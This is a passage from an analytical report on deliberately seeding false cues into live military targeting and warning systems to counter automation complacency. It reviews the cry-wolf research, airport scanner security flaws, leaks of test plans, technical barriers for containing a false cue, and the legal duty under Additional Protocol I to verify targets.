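The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people slower or less willing to respond to real ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several studies in which frequent false alarms lowered operators' trust in an alarm system and made them respond more slowly and less often. Evidence from real work and real emergencies is more mixed.

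Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar data from five air traffic control facilities to test whether false alerts weaken controllers' responses to true ones. Of the 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, 47% were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or to respond late. Many acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the aircraft themselves. A crew that can monitor the sky independently may be similarly resistant to false cues, but a crew that depends on the warning system has less other information to use.

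A rate of 47% is also far below the 98% in the weekly testing example, though some working systems do reach such levels. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that a system in West Africa produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and that experts judged 313 of them (over 99%) to be false.

Tornado warnings are a useful comparison because they concern rare and deadly events, but studies of how people respond to false alarms have had mixed results. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004 and found that expected tornado deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that the share of false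 alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action.

Deaths are a more serious measure than survey answers, although areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the first study did not capture. In the second study, residents' estimates of the false-alarm rate had no correlation with the actual rate in their county. Many residents may not have noticed the rate, which may explain the study's result. A crew would almost certainly notice it if testers disclosed every seeded warning.

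*Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how civilians responded to more than 3,000 alerts. People sought shelter quickly, and the researchers estimate that this prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties. But the response weakened over time, and the accuracy of the alerts could not explain the decline. The response was weakest when people had lived under a long state of emergency. Civilians are freer to ignore a siren than soldiers on duty are. Still, if alerts wear people down regardless of their accuracy, each deliberate false warning may do some harm, even if the testers explain it well afterwards.

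The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real but far from inevitable. The danger is probably greatest for a crew that has no independent sensor and sees many more tests than real warnings. A missile battery crew tested weekly fits that description fairly well.

### Trust in an aid with added errors

Seeding also makes an aid look less reliable than it is. With eight extra false nominations a month, the analysts see 16 wrong ones out of 408, and an aid that is 98% reliable looks about 96% reliable. Analysts who judge the aid by the nominations they see will trust it less than they should.

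Prompt disclosure should in principle prevent this by letting analysts disregard the testers' errors when judging the aid, but they may find that hard to do. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites earlier findings that people search differently depending on whether they learned how common a target is from experience or from instructions. An analyst who has seen two false nominations in a month may keep expecting two, even after being told that one was a test. Analysts also seldom learn whether real nominations were correct, so tests could supply most of the confirmed errors they hear about.

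Research on public warnings is more encouraging. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Giving people information afterwards can also make them more willing to accept repeated false alarms. However, this advice is for agencies that issue public warnings, and it does not address errors that testers plant on purpose. Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, which would tell operators promptly that an error was a test and then measure how much they rely on the aid.

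A military could publish the aid's error rate each month, excluding the seeded cues. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) cites research that people perceive risks more accurately once they know the probabilities. The published rate would be an estimate, since many real errors are never discovered, but it would stop analysts from blaming the aid for false cues that testers planted.

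Some loss of trust may even be useful. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a simulator study in which false alarms had benefits over perfect alarms. Drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. A targeting aid also misses targets, and an analyst who trusted it slightly too little might search more of the imagery unaided. But the analyst would also work more slowly and reject more correct nominations.

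### Failures in training as a remedy for complacency

If people become complacent because an aid rarely fails, letting them see it fail should reduce their complacency. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid missed, while others only heard that it might fail.

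Experience worked better than a warning. Participants who had seen the aid miss faults were less complacent about its alarms and made fewer errors of omission, but they were just as complacent about its diagnoses and no better at resisting wrong ones. They had apparently learned to distrust only the function that had failed, much as the students in the letter search improved only at the letter they had practised. With 24 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on errors of commission.

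This suggests that in the analysts' office, seeded false nominations might make people warier of false nominations but would not teach them to look for launchers the aid had missed. To teach that, testers would have to withhold real detections, which is the most dangerous kind of test to run live.

The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency in experts or novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues shows that experience of failure can at least reduce some errors, but the review gives a commander good reason to doubt that an occasional seeded cue would solve the problem.

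The participants in that experiment also experienced the failures in training, where a wrong response could not hurt anyone. Their improvement therefore supports letting operators experience failures, but only weakly supports doing so in live operations. Live tests would justify the extra danger only if they achieved something that training cannot, such as keeping analysts wary during the long stretches between courses.

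### Trust in commanders

We can mostly only guess how soldiers would regard a commander who plants false cues. Soldiers are used to being assessed. Christianson and colleagues, two of whom were serving officers, point out that aircrew are evaluated continuously and propose that militaries similarly monitor people who work with AI. But an assessor in the cockpit does not falsify the instruments during a combat mission, and soldiers may resent being deceived more than being observed.

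Announcing the programme in advance and keeping only the timing of tests secret, as at airports, would probably help. Mackie also advises that openness can strengthen trust in a warning and in the agency that issues it. A commander could say roughly how often tests occur and what happens to the scores.

Keeping the whole programme secret would be riskier, because the analysts would probably find out. If a commander assured a crew that a seeded warning was real and the crew later learned otherwise, they would have less reason to believe that commander's assurance that "this is not a test" during a real attack, when they would most need to rely on it.

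The effects would also depend on how the scores are used. Reprimanding the lowest scorer, who may only have been unlucky, would give the rest of the office reason to think the programme unfair. It would also give analysts a reason to protect their scores by rejecting any nomination they doubted. If all eight did so, the office could reject 47 correct nominations a month instead of 20.

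## The injection path as a security weakness

The injection path is the software, accounts and procedures that testers use to put convincing false cues on an operator's screen during a live operation. An enemy would want the same ability. Deceiving a targeting aid from outside takes decoys, camouflage or jamming, and the enemy may never learn whether they worked. Someone who gained control of the injection path would not have to fool any sensors, and might also find a stock of realistic fakes and a record of which ones operators had believed.

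### Four ways to exploit a testing programme

The most direct attack is to insert false cues that seem to come from the aid itself. In the analysts' office, an intruder could cause a harmless building to be passed up the chain as a target, or overload the analysts with work. At a missile battery in automatic mode, a false track could cause a launch.

An intruder could also pass off a real cue as a test. Testers must be able to withdraw a seeded cue and tell the crew that it was false. An intruder who could do the same with a real warning could hide an attack. The crew would probably believe the message, because every earlier one had been true.

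If a test schedule leaks, an enemy can use it to attack when the crew is more likely to hesitate, such as on Tuesday nights if a battery's tests always come then. A crew that learns the schedule will check carefully when a test is due, which makes its score a poor measure of how it performs the rest of the week.

Stored scores show which crews check least. Individual analysts' scores differ mostly by chance, so an enemy would learn as little from them as a commander would. Pooled results are more reliable and therefore more dangerous. If a year of tests showed that a force caught 90% of invented launchers but only half of the trucks labelled as launchers, an enemy with those results would know which kind of mistake to encourage.

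### Security research on airport scanners

Airport baggage scanners have for years used a function called threat image projection to add false weapons to X-ray images, so they give some idea of how well organisations protect an injection path. In February 2014 the security researcher Billy Rios reported on a Rapiscan 522 B scanner that he and his colleague Terry McCorkle had bought second-hand on eBay. According to Dark Reading's *TSA Carry-On Baggage Scanners Easy To Hack* (2014), they found that an insider or an outside attacker could misuse the function to alter what the screener saw. In Rios's worst case, the screener would not know that the bag held a real weapon. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, required threat image projection on all its baggage scanners.

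The researchers reported the flaws to ICS-CERT, a US government team that dealt with weaknesses in industrial control systems. Softpedia reported that the manufacturer replied that the researchers' machine must have been misconfigured and denied that the attack would work, while the TSA said it used a different version of the software. Six months later, Rios said that as far as he knew the TSA had fixed nothing. The TSA had told him that its software "cannot be hacked or fooled", according to Tom's Guide's *Airport X-Ray Scanners Are Vulnerable to Hackers*.

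The TSA had a point, because a flaw in a second-hand machine does not prove that the same flaw existed at checkpoints. Rios also saw no sign that the scanners were connected to the internet, so an attacker would probably have needed an insider or physical access. But the TSA's assurance soon looked too confident. By 31 August 2015 it had disconnected all its screening equipment from its network, because some machines ran operating systems that their makers no longer supported. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *IT Management Challenges Continue in TSA's Security Technology Integrated Program* (2016) reports that the equipment was still offline that December. (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department.)

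The auditors also tested 74 of the servers behind the equipment and found 12,282 serious vulnerabilities on 71 of them. One vulnerability dated from 1999. Staff had held back some software updates for fear of slowing the system down, and the TSA's contracts did not guarantee its own staff the administrator passwords for servers at airports. For years the agency had not classed this equipment as information technology, so its purchasing contracts left out the usual security requirements. An armed force could make the same mistake if it treated an injection tool as training equipment.

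Improvement since then has been slow. A later audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the TSA still needed time, money and contract changes to bring security requirements into the scanner network. Testing was much more serious by 2023. Colón (2023), in *Transportation Screening Equipment (TSE) Cybersecurity Briefing*, describes penetration tests, trials of whether a machine can keep screening during a cyberattack, and a rating from 0 ("do not use") to 5 (low risk). *TSA seeks input on automated testing platform for airport screening* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the TSA asked industry for a self-contained laptop that could run penetration tests on screening lanes automatically. These measures apply to screening equipment in general and don't show whether anyone changed the projection function itself.

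Rios and McCorkle demonstrated a weakness in one machine and did not attack a working checkpoint. Their finding should still warn military testers, because the machine was a mature commercial product in daily use at airports. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Dark Reading that "stuff done in secret gets really shoddy security". A military injection path would be more secret than an airport scanner, and independent researchers could not buy one on eBay to test.

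### Leaks from the testers' own side

The best-documented leaks of test plans came from colleagues rather than enemies. On 28 April 2006, a TSA office sent a message headed "Notice of Possible Security Test" to about 388 users of an internal email system. It described how undercover testers were getting through airport security and what one of them looked like. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it. Four recipients worked at airports the testers had not yet visited, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009).

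The TSA denied that the email had compromised the tests and pointed out that airport police had already spread the news. Even if the agency was right, the information had reached hundreds of people while 11 airports still had to be tested. Nobody at the TSA told the testers, so they had no chance to change their methods.

Ervin, a former DHS inspector general, says in *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin Before the House Homeland Security Committee* (2007) that investigators had also confirmed tip-offs at San Francisco and at Jackson, Mississippi. He thought officials disliked being embarrassed by poor results. Guards had a similar incentive at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site that stores enriched uranium. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) concerns a June 2003 test of the guard force there. Two guards had seen computer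 simulations of all four attack scenarios shortly before the test, and the inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable", as POGO, a watchdog group, reported.

Ervin's testimony also shows how exposed test scores can help an attacker. He cites press reports that screeners failed 75% of the TSA's undercover tests in Los Angeles, 60% at Chicago O'Hare and 20% in San Francisco. An attacker who believed these figures would expect to be nearly four times as likely to get a weapon through in Los Angeles as in San Francisco. But Ervin suspected that tip-offs might explain San Francisco's good result. If so, its managers were misled about their own security, and an attacker who knew about the tip-offs would have understood it better than they did.

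### Controls for each exposure

No single control deals with everything, and some of them restrict what testers can do.

| Exposure | Main controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| False cues that seem to come from the aid | Signed items, separate authorisation, no injection when any check fails | A trusted insider, or an approver who no longer reads the items |
| Real cues dismissed as tests | No ability to remove or relabel real data | Operators who suspect a test without being told |
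| Leaked test schedules | Random timing, very few people informed | Those who have to know for safety reasons |
| Scores that reveal weak crews | Restricted access, early deletion | Those who need the results to fix problems |

A digital signature is a code calculated from an item's contents and a secret key. A computer can use it to confirm that the holder of the key approved the item and that nobody has altered it since. The system can check the signature without showing it to the analyst, so it need not reveal which items are tests. The aid must sign its own cues as well, because if only test items were signed, an intruder's unsigned false cue would pass as real. Colón recommends trusted certificates, which rest on the same principle, for communications between machines. Colón also recommends ending shared accounts so that each action can be traced to a person.

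Under separate authorisation, the person who writes a seeded cue cannot also release it. Ideally, the person who releases it would answer to a different commander, and the military would hold the keys instead of leaving them with a contractor.

If a signature is missing, an approval has expired or the system can't reach the testers, the software should inject nothing. An intruder could then stop the tests by breaking one of the checks, but losing a month of test results would do little harm. The same default would be dangerous for real cues, because discarding a genuine warning that arrives with a damaged signature could hide an attack. The system should display such a warning with a caution.

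The injection software should also be unable to delete, hide or relabel anything it did not create, so that even an intruder who took it over could not use it to erase a real missile track. However, this restriction rules out tests that withhold a real detection. Tests that instead merge a false launcher into raw imagery would have to use a copy, to keep the original intact.

It is safest not to write down a test schedule, so that there is no list of dates to steal. Software could instead choose the moment of each test at random, within limits that a supervisor sets. Some people still need to know about the test, particularly anyone who might act on the cue. Under the TSA's rules, undercover testers gave notice immediately before they began, for their safety, but checkpoint managers and supervisors were not told. Giving late notice to few people leaves less time for a leak, but also less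 time to sort out a misunderstanding.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) covers airport screeners' tests and scores, performance data from equipment, and the images that projection systems use. Only people who need this information for their work, including supervisors, may see it.

Too much secrecy can also keep findings from the people who need to act on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that DHS restricted a finding from undercover checkpoint tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The restriction kept the auditors from discussing the finding with the agency that would have to fix the problem. In March 2026, nearly five months after the inspector general issued the report, the TSA had still not formally responded. A military could avoid this by giving pooled results to the people responsible for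 training and for the aid. It could delete individual scores soon after each debriefing.

### The trusted insider and the suspicious operator

Someone with legitimate access to the injection path is the hardest threat to control. A malicious tester already has an account, knows what a convincing fake looks like and can describe it as an ordinary test. If a separate person must authorise each cue, the tester needs an accomplice or an inattentive approver. An inattentive approver may be easy to find. In a force of a thousand analysts who each receive one seeded cue a month, someone has to approve nearly 50 cues every working day. Like the analysts, the approver could stop checking because almost every item is harmless.

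A daily check of the false cues that appeared on screens against those that testers had authorised would help catch an insider who bypassed the approver, but not one whose cue the approver had accepted without careful review.

An attacker can exploit operators' habit of suspecting a test without having access to the system. According to Fox News, the TSA's administrator said that the 2006 email went out because terrorists might be posing as official testers. The inspector general did not believe this explanation, partly because nobody had alerted the FBI. But the worry is reasonable, because an attacker can claim to be a tester wherever people know that official testers are at work.

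In a targeting cell, the habit could also hide an enemy's deception. Suppose the enemy parks decoys that the aid mistakes for launchers. An analyst sees that one of the nominations is false, assumes it was seeded as a test and rejects it. The rejection is correct, but if the analyst doesn't report it, nobody learns that the enemy has found a way to fool the aid. At one seeded cue per analyst per month, about half of all false nominations would be tests, so the assumption would often be correct, which would make it hard to unlearn. Prompt disclosure should help, because an analyst who learns that a rejected nomination was not a test has a reason to report it. It wouldn't help a missile crew with a minute to decide, because any hesitation would come before the disclosure.

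### The comparison with training and maintenance inputs

Supporters of seeding could reply, with some justification, that live military systems already accept artificial data and outside changes, so one more input adds little risk. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Airborne LVC Training* (Call and Lechner, 2018) describes a US Air Force project to feed simulated aircraft and missile sites into the live avionics of fighters in flight. The National Security Agency approved the project's encryption device, which keeps four levels of secrecy apart. The project also built a device to control what data passes between those levels, but only to show that this was feasible, and did not seek accreditation for it. Call and Lechner expected many of the remaining obstacles to concern security and policy more than engineering.

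Maintenance inputs can be even more powerful. The TSA's scanner network existed partly to send software updates to machines automatically, and anyone who can replace a machine's software can make it display anything. *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners* (Patringenaru, 2014) reports that a university team altered the operating software of an airport body scanner so that it showed an "all-clear" image when it had detected contraband. The attack did not misuse a test function. eWeek's *Airport Security Not Secure Enough, Researcher Reveals at Black Hat* (2014) reports that Rios also found built-in passwords for service technicians in a device that checks for traces of explosives. If a targeting aid had maintenance access that weak, an intruder would have little need for the injection path.

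The reply therefore holds only where the existing inputs are well protected and the injection path uses the same protections without adding new accounts or connections. Closing an input also has drawbacks. The TSA could not maintain its machines remotely while they were offline, and Colón argues that leaving such equipment disconnected is "no longer viable".

A false cue has to enter the system while the crew is making real decisions, so the injection path must stay open when misuse would do the most damage. By contrast, a force can switch off training inputs before a mission, as the Navy researchers wanted for simulated aircraft, and technicians can usually do maintenance while a system is out of action.

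Seeding also makes an intruder's false cues easier to overlook. In a system that never receives deliberate false cues during operations, an invented launcher points to a fault or an attack, and someone should investigate. Once testers add eight a month, staff may assume that a ninth is also theirs. The analysts' office could largely prevent this mistake by promptly checking the testers' records, since a nomination can wait, but a missile battery would usually have to fire or hold fire before anyone could check them.

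## Containing a false cue inside a live system

Suppose the injection path is secure and an authorised tester sends one of the eight analysts a false nomination that places a missile launcher in an empty field. The barriers around the test matter most if the analyst accepts the nomination and starts to pass it on.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists safeguards for unmanned weapons in order of effectiveness: designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered safety devices, installing warnings, and using signs, procedures and training. Putting a false cue into a live operation rules out the first option, because the test adds the hazard on purpose. Testers should therefore use software and hardware to stop the cue wherever possible, rather than relying on people to remember instructions.

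### Deciding whether to test today

Hospitals face a similar decision when they stage emergencies on working wards, with a mannequin as the patient and real patients nearby. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) describes 74 unannounced simulated cardiac arrests at a New York City hospital, where the responding teams presumed the emergency was real. Monthly emails had told staff that such simulations would happen, but not when. At least three simulation staff attended each one. The exercises exposed 106 distinct safety problems, four of which needed fixing immediately.

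The heads of each unit had agreed beforehand on "no-go" criteria, the conditions under which organisers cancel, postpone or move a simulation. Bajaj, Minors and colleagues had recommended such criteria in *"No-Go Considerations" for In Situ Simulation Safety* (2018). The British Columbia Simulation Network's *Pre and Post In Situ Simulation Safety Checklist* (2019) turns them into a form. Before a session, the organisers and the unit's leader consider staffing, the number and condition of patients, shift handovers and any serious event that has just occurred, then tick a box for "go" or "no go".

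A targeting office could adapt this form. The officer in charge would refuse a test when the office is short of analysts or behind on its queue, when a shift is changing, when friendly troops need strikes urgently, or when the link to any headquarters that might receive the nomination is down. The same conditions would end a test already under way.

Such rules fail if the officer doesn't know what a neighbouring unit is planning, or wants the results badly enough to approve a test without proper checks. They can also stay informal. In *Uncovering success stories*, a study of Canadian emergency departments, most interviewees had no-go criteria, but only three used a formal checklist before each session.

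Hospitals that apply their criteria strictly cancel many simulations. *Design of simulation-based medical education* reports cancellation rates of 28% to 67% for unannounced simulations, though the rate seems to fall as a programme matures. In *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, organisers cancelled 30 of 66 simulations, 12 of them because of acutely ill patients, and completed 30 of the 36 they started. Cancellation rates of 28% to 67% would cut the analysts' 96 seeded cues a year to between 32 and 69.

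Cancelling tests on busy days also biases the results. An emergency department in *National Emergency Department Overcrowding Scale as a Predictor* cancelled 6 of 16 simulations. Its crowding score eight hours beforehand averaged 161 on those days and 121 on the others. A targeting office with similar rules would test its analysts mainly on quiet days, although they probably check least when they are busy. At the pace of the first month of the Iran war, a conscientious officer might never approve a test.

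A partial remedy is to match the test to the workload. *Building an Adaptable Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Simulation Portfolio* describes a unit that uses a decision tree to choose a type of simulation that suits current staffing and patient numbers. Similarly, testers could send an analyst a simple invented object on a moderately busy day and immediately disclose that it was invented, and save complete fictional cases for quieter days.

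### One nomination from release to debrief

On a quiet day, the officer approves the test and the false launcher enters the analyst's queue. An observer who knows which nomination is false watches it from then on and can stop the test at any time. *Exercise Management Considerations for Live, Virtual, and Constructive (LVC) Training* (Kaste, Neville and colleagues, 2015) explains that complex US Navy air exercises sometimes have a range safety officer with a similar role. Anyone taking part in these exercises can also call "terminate" to end an engagement or "knock it off" to end the exercise. The analyst can't make such a call because they don't know a test is under way.

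People around the analyst may still notice that something is wrong. *In Situ Simulation Safety Checklist* (Brazil and Purdy, 2018) advises hospitals to name a safety lead and to encourage uninvolved staff, patients and families to raise concerns with that person. An office could have a phone number for doubts about any nomination, as long as whoever answers knows about the test. The observer could miss a conversation at the next desk or get drawn into real work, so they should have no other duties that day.

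Next, the office's software should block the nomination from being sent to any other system. The Department of Defense guide similarly restricts broadcasting messages in training mode. The block fails if the analyst reads the coordinates over the phone or types them into a chat, because they are then no longer marked as a test.

The block on weapon release should depend on the false cue's location rather than on the message reporting it. The strike-planning system could keep a list of the coordinates of all active false cues and refuse to produce a strike order for anything near them. This would work even if the analyst and the approving officer both believed that a false cue was a real launcher. But an ally's planning system might not have the list, and if an entry stayed on it after the test, the system would also refuse to target a real launcher that later parked there.

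The guide also recommends that an unmanned weapon fire only after receiving two independent messages in the right order, each generated by a separate action by the controller. This protects well against a stray keystroke or a software fault, but much less against a convincing false target, because the controller may take both actions in the same mistaken belief. Saratoga's missile crew took every step towards launch in this way.

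The nomination also needs to expire before anyone could act on it. If the fastest strike approval on record took two hours, a limit of 30 minutes leaves a wide margin. The clock should start when the nomination enters the queue, even though some nominations will then expire before the analyst opens them. The limit can fail if an urgent case moves faster than any before it, or if someone copies the nomination without its expiry time.

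As soon as the analyst accepts or rejects the nomination, or the time runs out, the system should withdraw it automatically and disclose the test. If withdrawal needs a command from the testers' computer, a broken connection will leave the false launcher on the screen. A safer design sends the display a regular signal while the test is running, and the display drops the seeded cue when the signal stops. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) requires a similar device, a watchdog timer, to detect when a safety-critical computer has stopped working properly. Testers who want to see whether a senior officer also catches the error have to leave the nomination in place for longer, which makes safety depend more on all the other barriers.

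Withdrawing the original nomination doesn't remove copies of it, so every person and system that received it should confirm the withdrawal, and the test should stay open until all of them have. However, people may click "confirm" without reading, just as they accept nominations without checking. Testers also can't ask for confirmation from recipients they don't know about.

Hospitals have the same problem with physical props. Raemer, Hannenberg and Mullen (2018), in *Simulation Safety First*, warn of participants who restock their supply bags with expired drugs or ampoules refilled with water. The British Columbia Simulation Network tells organisers to label mock items clearly, count them before and after the session, and notify everyone who may be affected that the simulation is over. Software can similarly count copies of a file, but not what people have written in notebooks.

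Finally, the testers correct the records. They should keep the log entry and mark it as a test, since an investigator may need it later, but remove the launcher from the target database, the activity statistics and any data that will retrain the aid. The 2021 guide recommends that operators be able to switch off a weapon's learning mode, and that newly learned behaviour have no effect on safety functions until someone has validated it. Corrections come too late if the false launcher has already affected something else, such as a weekly summary that counts three launchers in the district instead of two, or a new version of the aid that began training the night before.

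Bentley and colleagues debriefed participants for 10 to 30 minutes immediately after each simulation and later told them what the hospital had fixed. Debriefing the analysts is also the last chance to find a stray copy of the false cue, because the observer can ask whom each analyst told.

### Training modes in weapon software

Weapon designers usually separate training from operations by switching the whole system into another mode. In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense recommends keeping tactical, training and machine-learning modes distinct to prevent accidental firing, for example with a training mode that disables fire-control messages. A system should also reject any command that isn't valid in its current mode.

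Under the Department of Defense's 2010 handbook, the software must also verify that any safety interlocks bypassed for a test or training session are back in place when the system returns to normal operation. The design must make it impossible to mistake real equipment for a simulated item. Reviewers should also check that the system can't change safety-related states without the operator's knowledge.

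These rules don't suit live seeding well, because they treat training as a state of the whole machine, whereas a seeded cue is a single training item inside a system that is ready to fire at everything else. The operator also must not know that anything has changed. Programmes may depart from the 2021 precepts if they document their reasons and the responsible authority accepts the risk, so the guide doesn't forbid such a test outright, but it puts the burden of proof on the testers.

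The guide describes a hazard that closely matches the missile battery case. A defensive system could accidentally release a weapon if it detected a false radar image while its firing power was still connected. The guide recommends keeping the power isolated until as late as possible, but a battery with a minute's warning may then reconnect it too late to respond.

### Visible and hidden marks

A false cue would be much easier to contain if it carried a mark identifying it as false. In training, instructors can use Link 16, a military data link, to send up to eight simulated attacking aircraft at a time to F/A-18s in flight, according to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation systems command. The designers of such systems already have to decide whether aircrew should see which tracks are simulated.

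Published sources differ on whether crew displays would distinguish simulated data from live data. Littler, McLean and Smith (2019), in *LVC-Enabled Range Technology*, set out design rules that require an aircraft to be able to shut out simulated data completely, and they see this as the basis for displays that show crews what is live. Kaste and colleagues expected simulated tracks would probably be unmarked on the crew's display, and pointed out that a crew might then manoeuvre to avoid a simulated aircraft while dangerously close to a real wingman. An instructor could reduce the risk by telling the crew over the radio how many of the approaching aircraft were real.

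A visible mark on a seeded cue spoils the test, because the analyst has nothing left to check. A hidden mark, which computers can read but the analyst's screen doesn't show, keeps the test intact but can disappear without anyone noticing. Another headquarters' software may drop the mark because it doesn't recognise the data field, or merge the false launcher with a real vehicle nearby. Littler and colleagues describe a related problem in the air, where a radar track with simulated data attached splits in two and it becomes unclear which track the data belongs to. They want every object to have a reference that lasts as long as the object does.

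A fault can also flip the mark. If a 1 in the computer's memory means "test" and a 0 means "real", a single error makes the system treat a false launcher as real. A hidden mark on a seeded cue deserves at least as much protection as the safe and armed states of a weapon, for which the 2010 handbook forbids such one-digit codes. For munitions, it requires a pattern of at least four digits for each state. The patterns may not be exact opposites, and no combination of up to three errors may turn "safe" into "armed". Four digits are too few to meet both conditions, because two four-digit patterns must differ in all four places to survive three errors, which makes them exact opposites. Five digits are enough, since 10100 and 01010 differ in four places and match in the fifth.

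Under the handbook, a weapon whose safe or armed code is unreadable should return to a safe state and notify the operator. A cue with an unreadable mark has no equally safe default, since treating it as a test could hide an attack. The analysts' office can at least keep the nomination on the screen and hold any strike until someone has checked by phone.

The best compromise is probably to hide the mark from the analyst but show it to everyone further along, with the separate list of coordinates as a backup. This would test only the analyst, because everyone after that would see the mark.

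### How much risk remains

At one seeded cue per analyst per month, the office of eight receives 96 a year. Assume that one in 10,000 escapes. (Nobody has measured the real rate.) The chance of at least one escape in a year is then

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^96 ≈ 0.0096

or about 1%. A commander responsible for one office might accept that. But 100 such offices would receive 9,600 seeded cues a year, and the force as a whole should expect about one escape annually, with a 62% chance of at least one.

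Testers would need about 30,000 seeded cues without an escape to be 95% confident that the escape rate is below 1 in 10,000. That would take one office more than 300 years, or 100 offices about three. Even the test unit at Cheyenne Mountain does not have a clean record that long. Engineers can test the software barriers thousands of times on a copy of the system, but those trials don't measure how often an analyst would pass on a cue by phone.

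The failure rates of several barriers can be multiplied together only if the barriers fail independently. In that case, if the block on passing on the cue, the time limit and the automatic withdrawal each fail once in 50 tests, all three should fail together only once in 125,000. But suppose all three use the same hidden mark to identify the false launcher, and the mark gets lost once in 5,000 tests. All three would then fail together about once in 4,800 tests, and adding another barrier that used the same mark would hardly improve that rate. Under the Department of Defense guide, designers are to minimise such common-cause failures. This is the main reason for the block on weapon release to use a separate list.

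Later reviewers may also catch an escaped test cue before it leads to a strike, and the risk should be weighed against the errors that already get through. If conscientious analysts reject 80% of wrong nominations, each office still accepts about 1.6 genuine errors a month, or some 1,900 a year across 100 offices. One escaped test adds very little to that total. This seems a fair argument for seeding a review queue, provided the tests reduce genuine errors, which nobody has yet shown. The comparison also somewhat understates the risk of seeding, because later reviewers may find it harder to catch a cue that testers built to be convincing.

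### From the review queue to nuclear warning

The same barriers give much less protection where there is less time, where nobody can reverse a mistake, or where the cue spreads quickly.

| Setting | Time to withdraw the cue | Chance to undo a mistake | Where the cue may spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review queue | Hours or days | Good until a strike | Headquarters that share the list |
| Strike about to be approved | Minutes | Poor once a weapon is on its way | Aircrew, artillery units, allies |
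| Ship self-defence | Seconds | Very poor after launch | Ships and aircraft on the data link |
| Nuclear warning | Minutes | Good for early precautions, none after a launch | National leaders, allies, perhaps the adversary |
| Real threat withheld, in any setting | No safe delay | None if the threat arrives first | Everyone who relies on the warning |

The design best suits a review queue with days to spare, because each barrier has time to work and the observer has time to notice if one doesn't. A false cue is much harder to contain when a strike is about to be approved. The approving officer is normally one of the safeguards against a false target, but can't be relied on as one while being tested. That leaves the list of coordinates to stop the strike, possibly with an aircraft already overhead. Testers could use a target that no aircraft can reach, but the officer might well notice.

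Even automatic barriers may not work in ship self-defence. The handbook requires that an operator be able to cancel a missile launch with a single action, and that software return the system to a safe state when people can't react in time. A ship under attack has no obviously safe state, since holding fire may let the incoming missile through. Software that withdraws false tracks within a second would also have to recognise them almost perfectly, because misclassifying a real missile as a test would remove the crew's warning.

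Nuclear warning allows a little more time, and officers with several independent sensors have recognised false attacks before. But weekly tests over 30 years would total 1,560, and at the assumed rate of 1 escape in 10,000 tests, the chance of at least one escape is 14%. Most escapes would probably end as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did, with some aircraft in the air and no missiles launched. Even a false alarm of that kind would be hard to justify by anything a test score could reveal.

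The barriers that stop a false cue from moving forward do not help when a test withholds a real threat, such as a launcher missing from the screen. An office could avoid delaying the genuine warning by sending the detection to a second analyst as usual and hiding it only from the one under test, though this would duplicate some work. A missile battery cannot do this because it has no second crew watching the same sky with its own launchers.

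## Legal duties, consent and responsibility

A commander who trusts these barriers also needs to know whether the law allows planting a false target in a live queue. No treaty or published US rule seems to mention the practice, so the answer has to come from rules written for other purposes.

### The duty to verify targets

The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer who has more time to verify a target therefore has to check more.

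More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. The US and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so the treaty does not bind any of the main parties to the war in which the US has used Maven most. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to verify targets part of customary law, which binds every state. The US does not accept every rule on the Red Cross's list of customary law, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets. Since 2023, the manual has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

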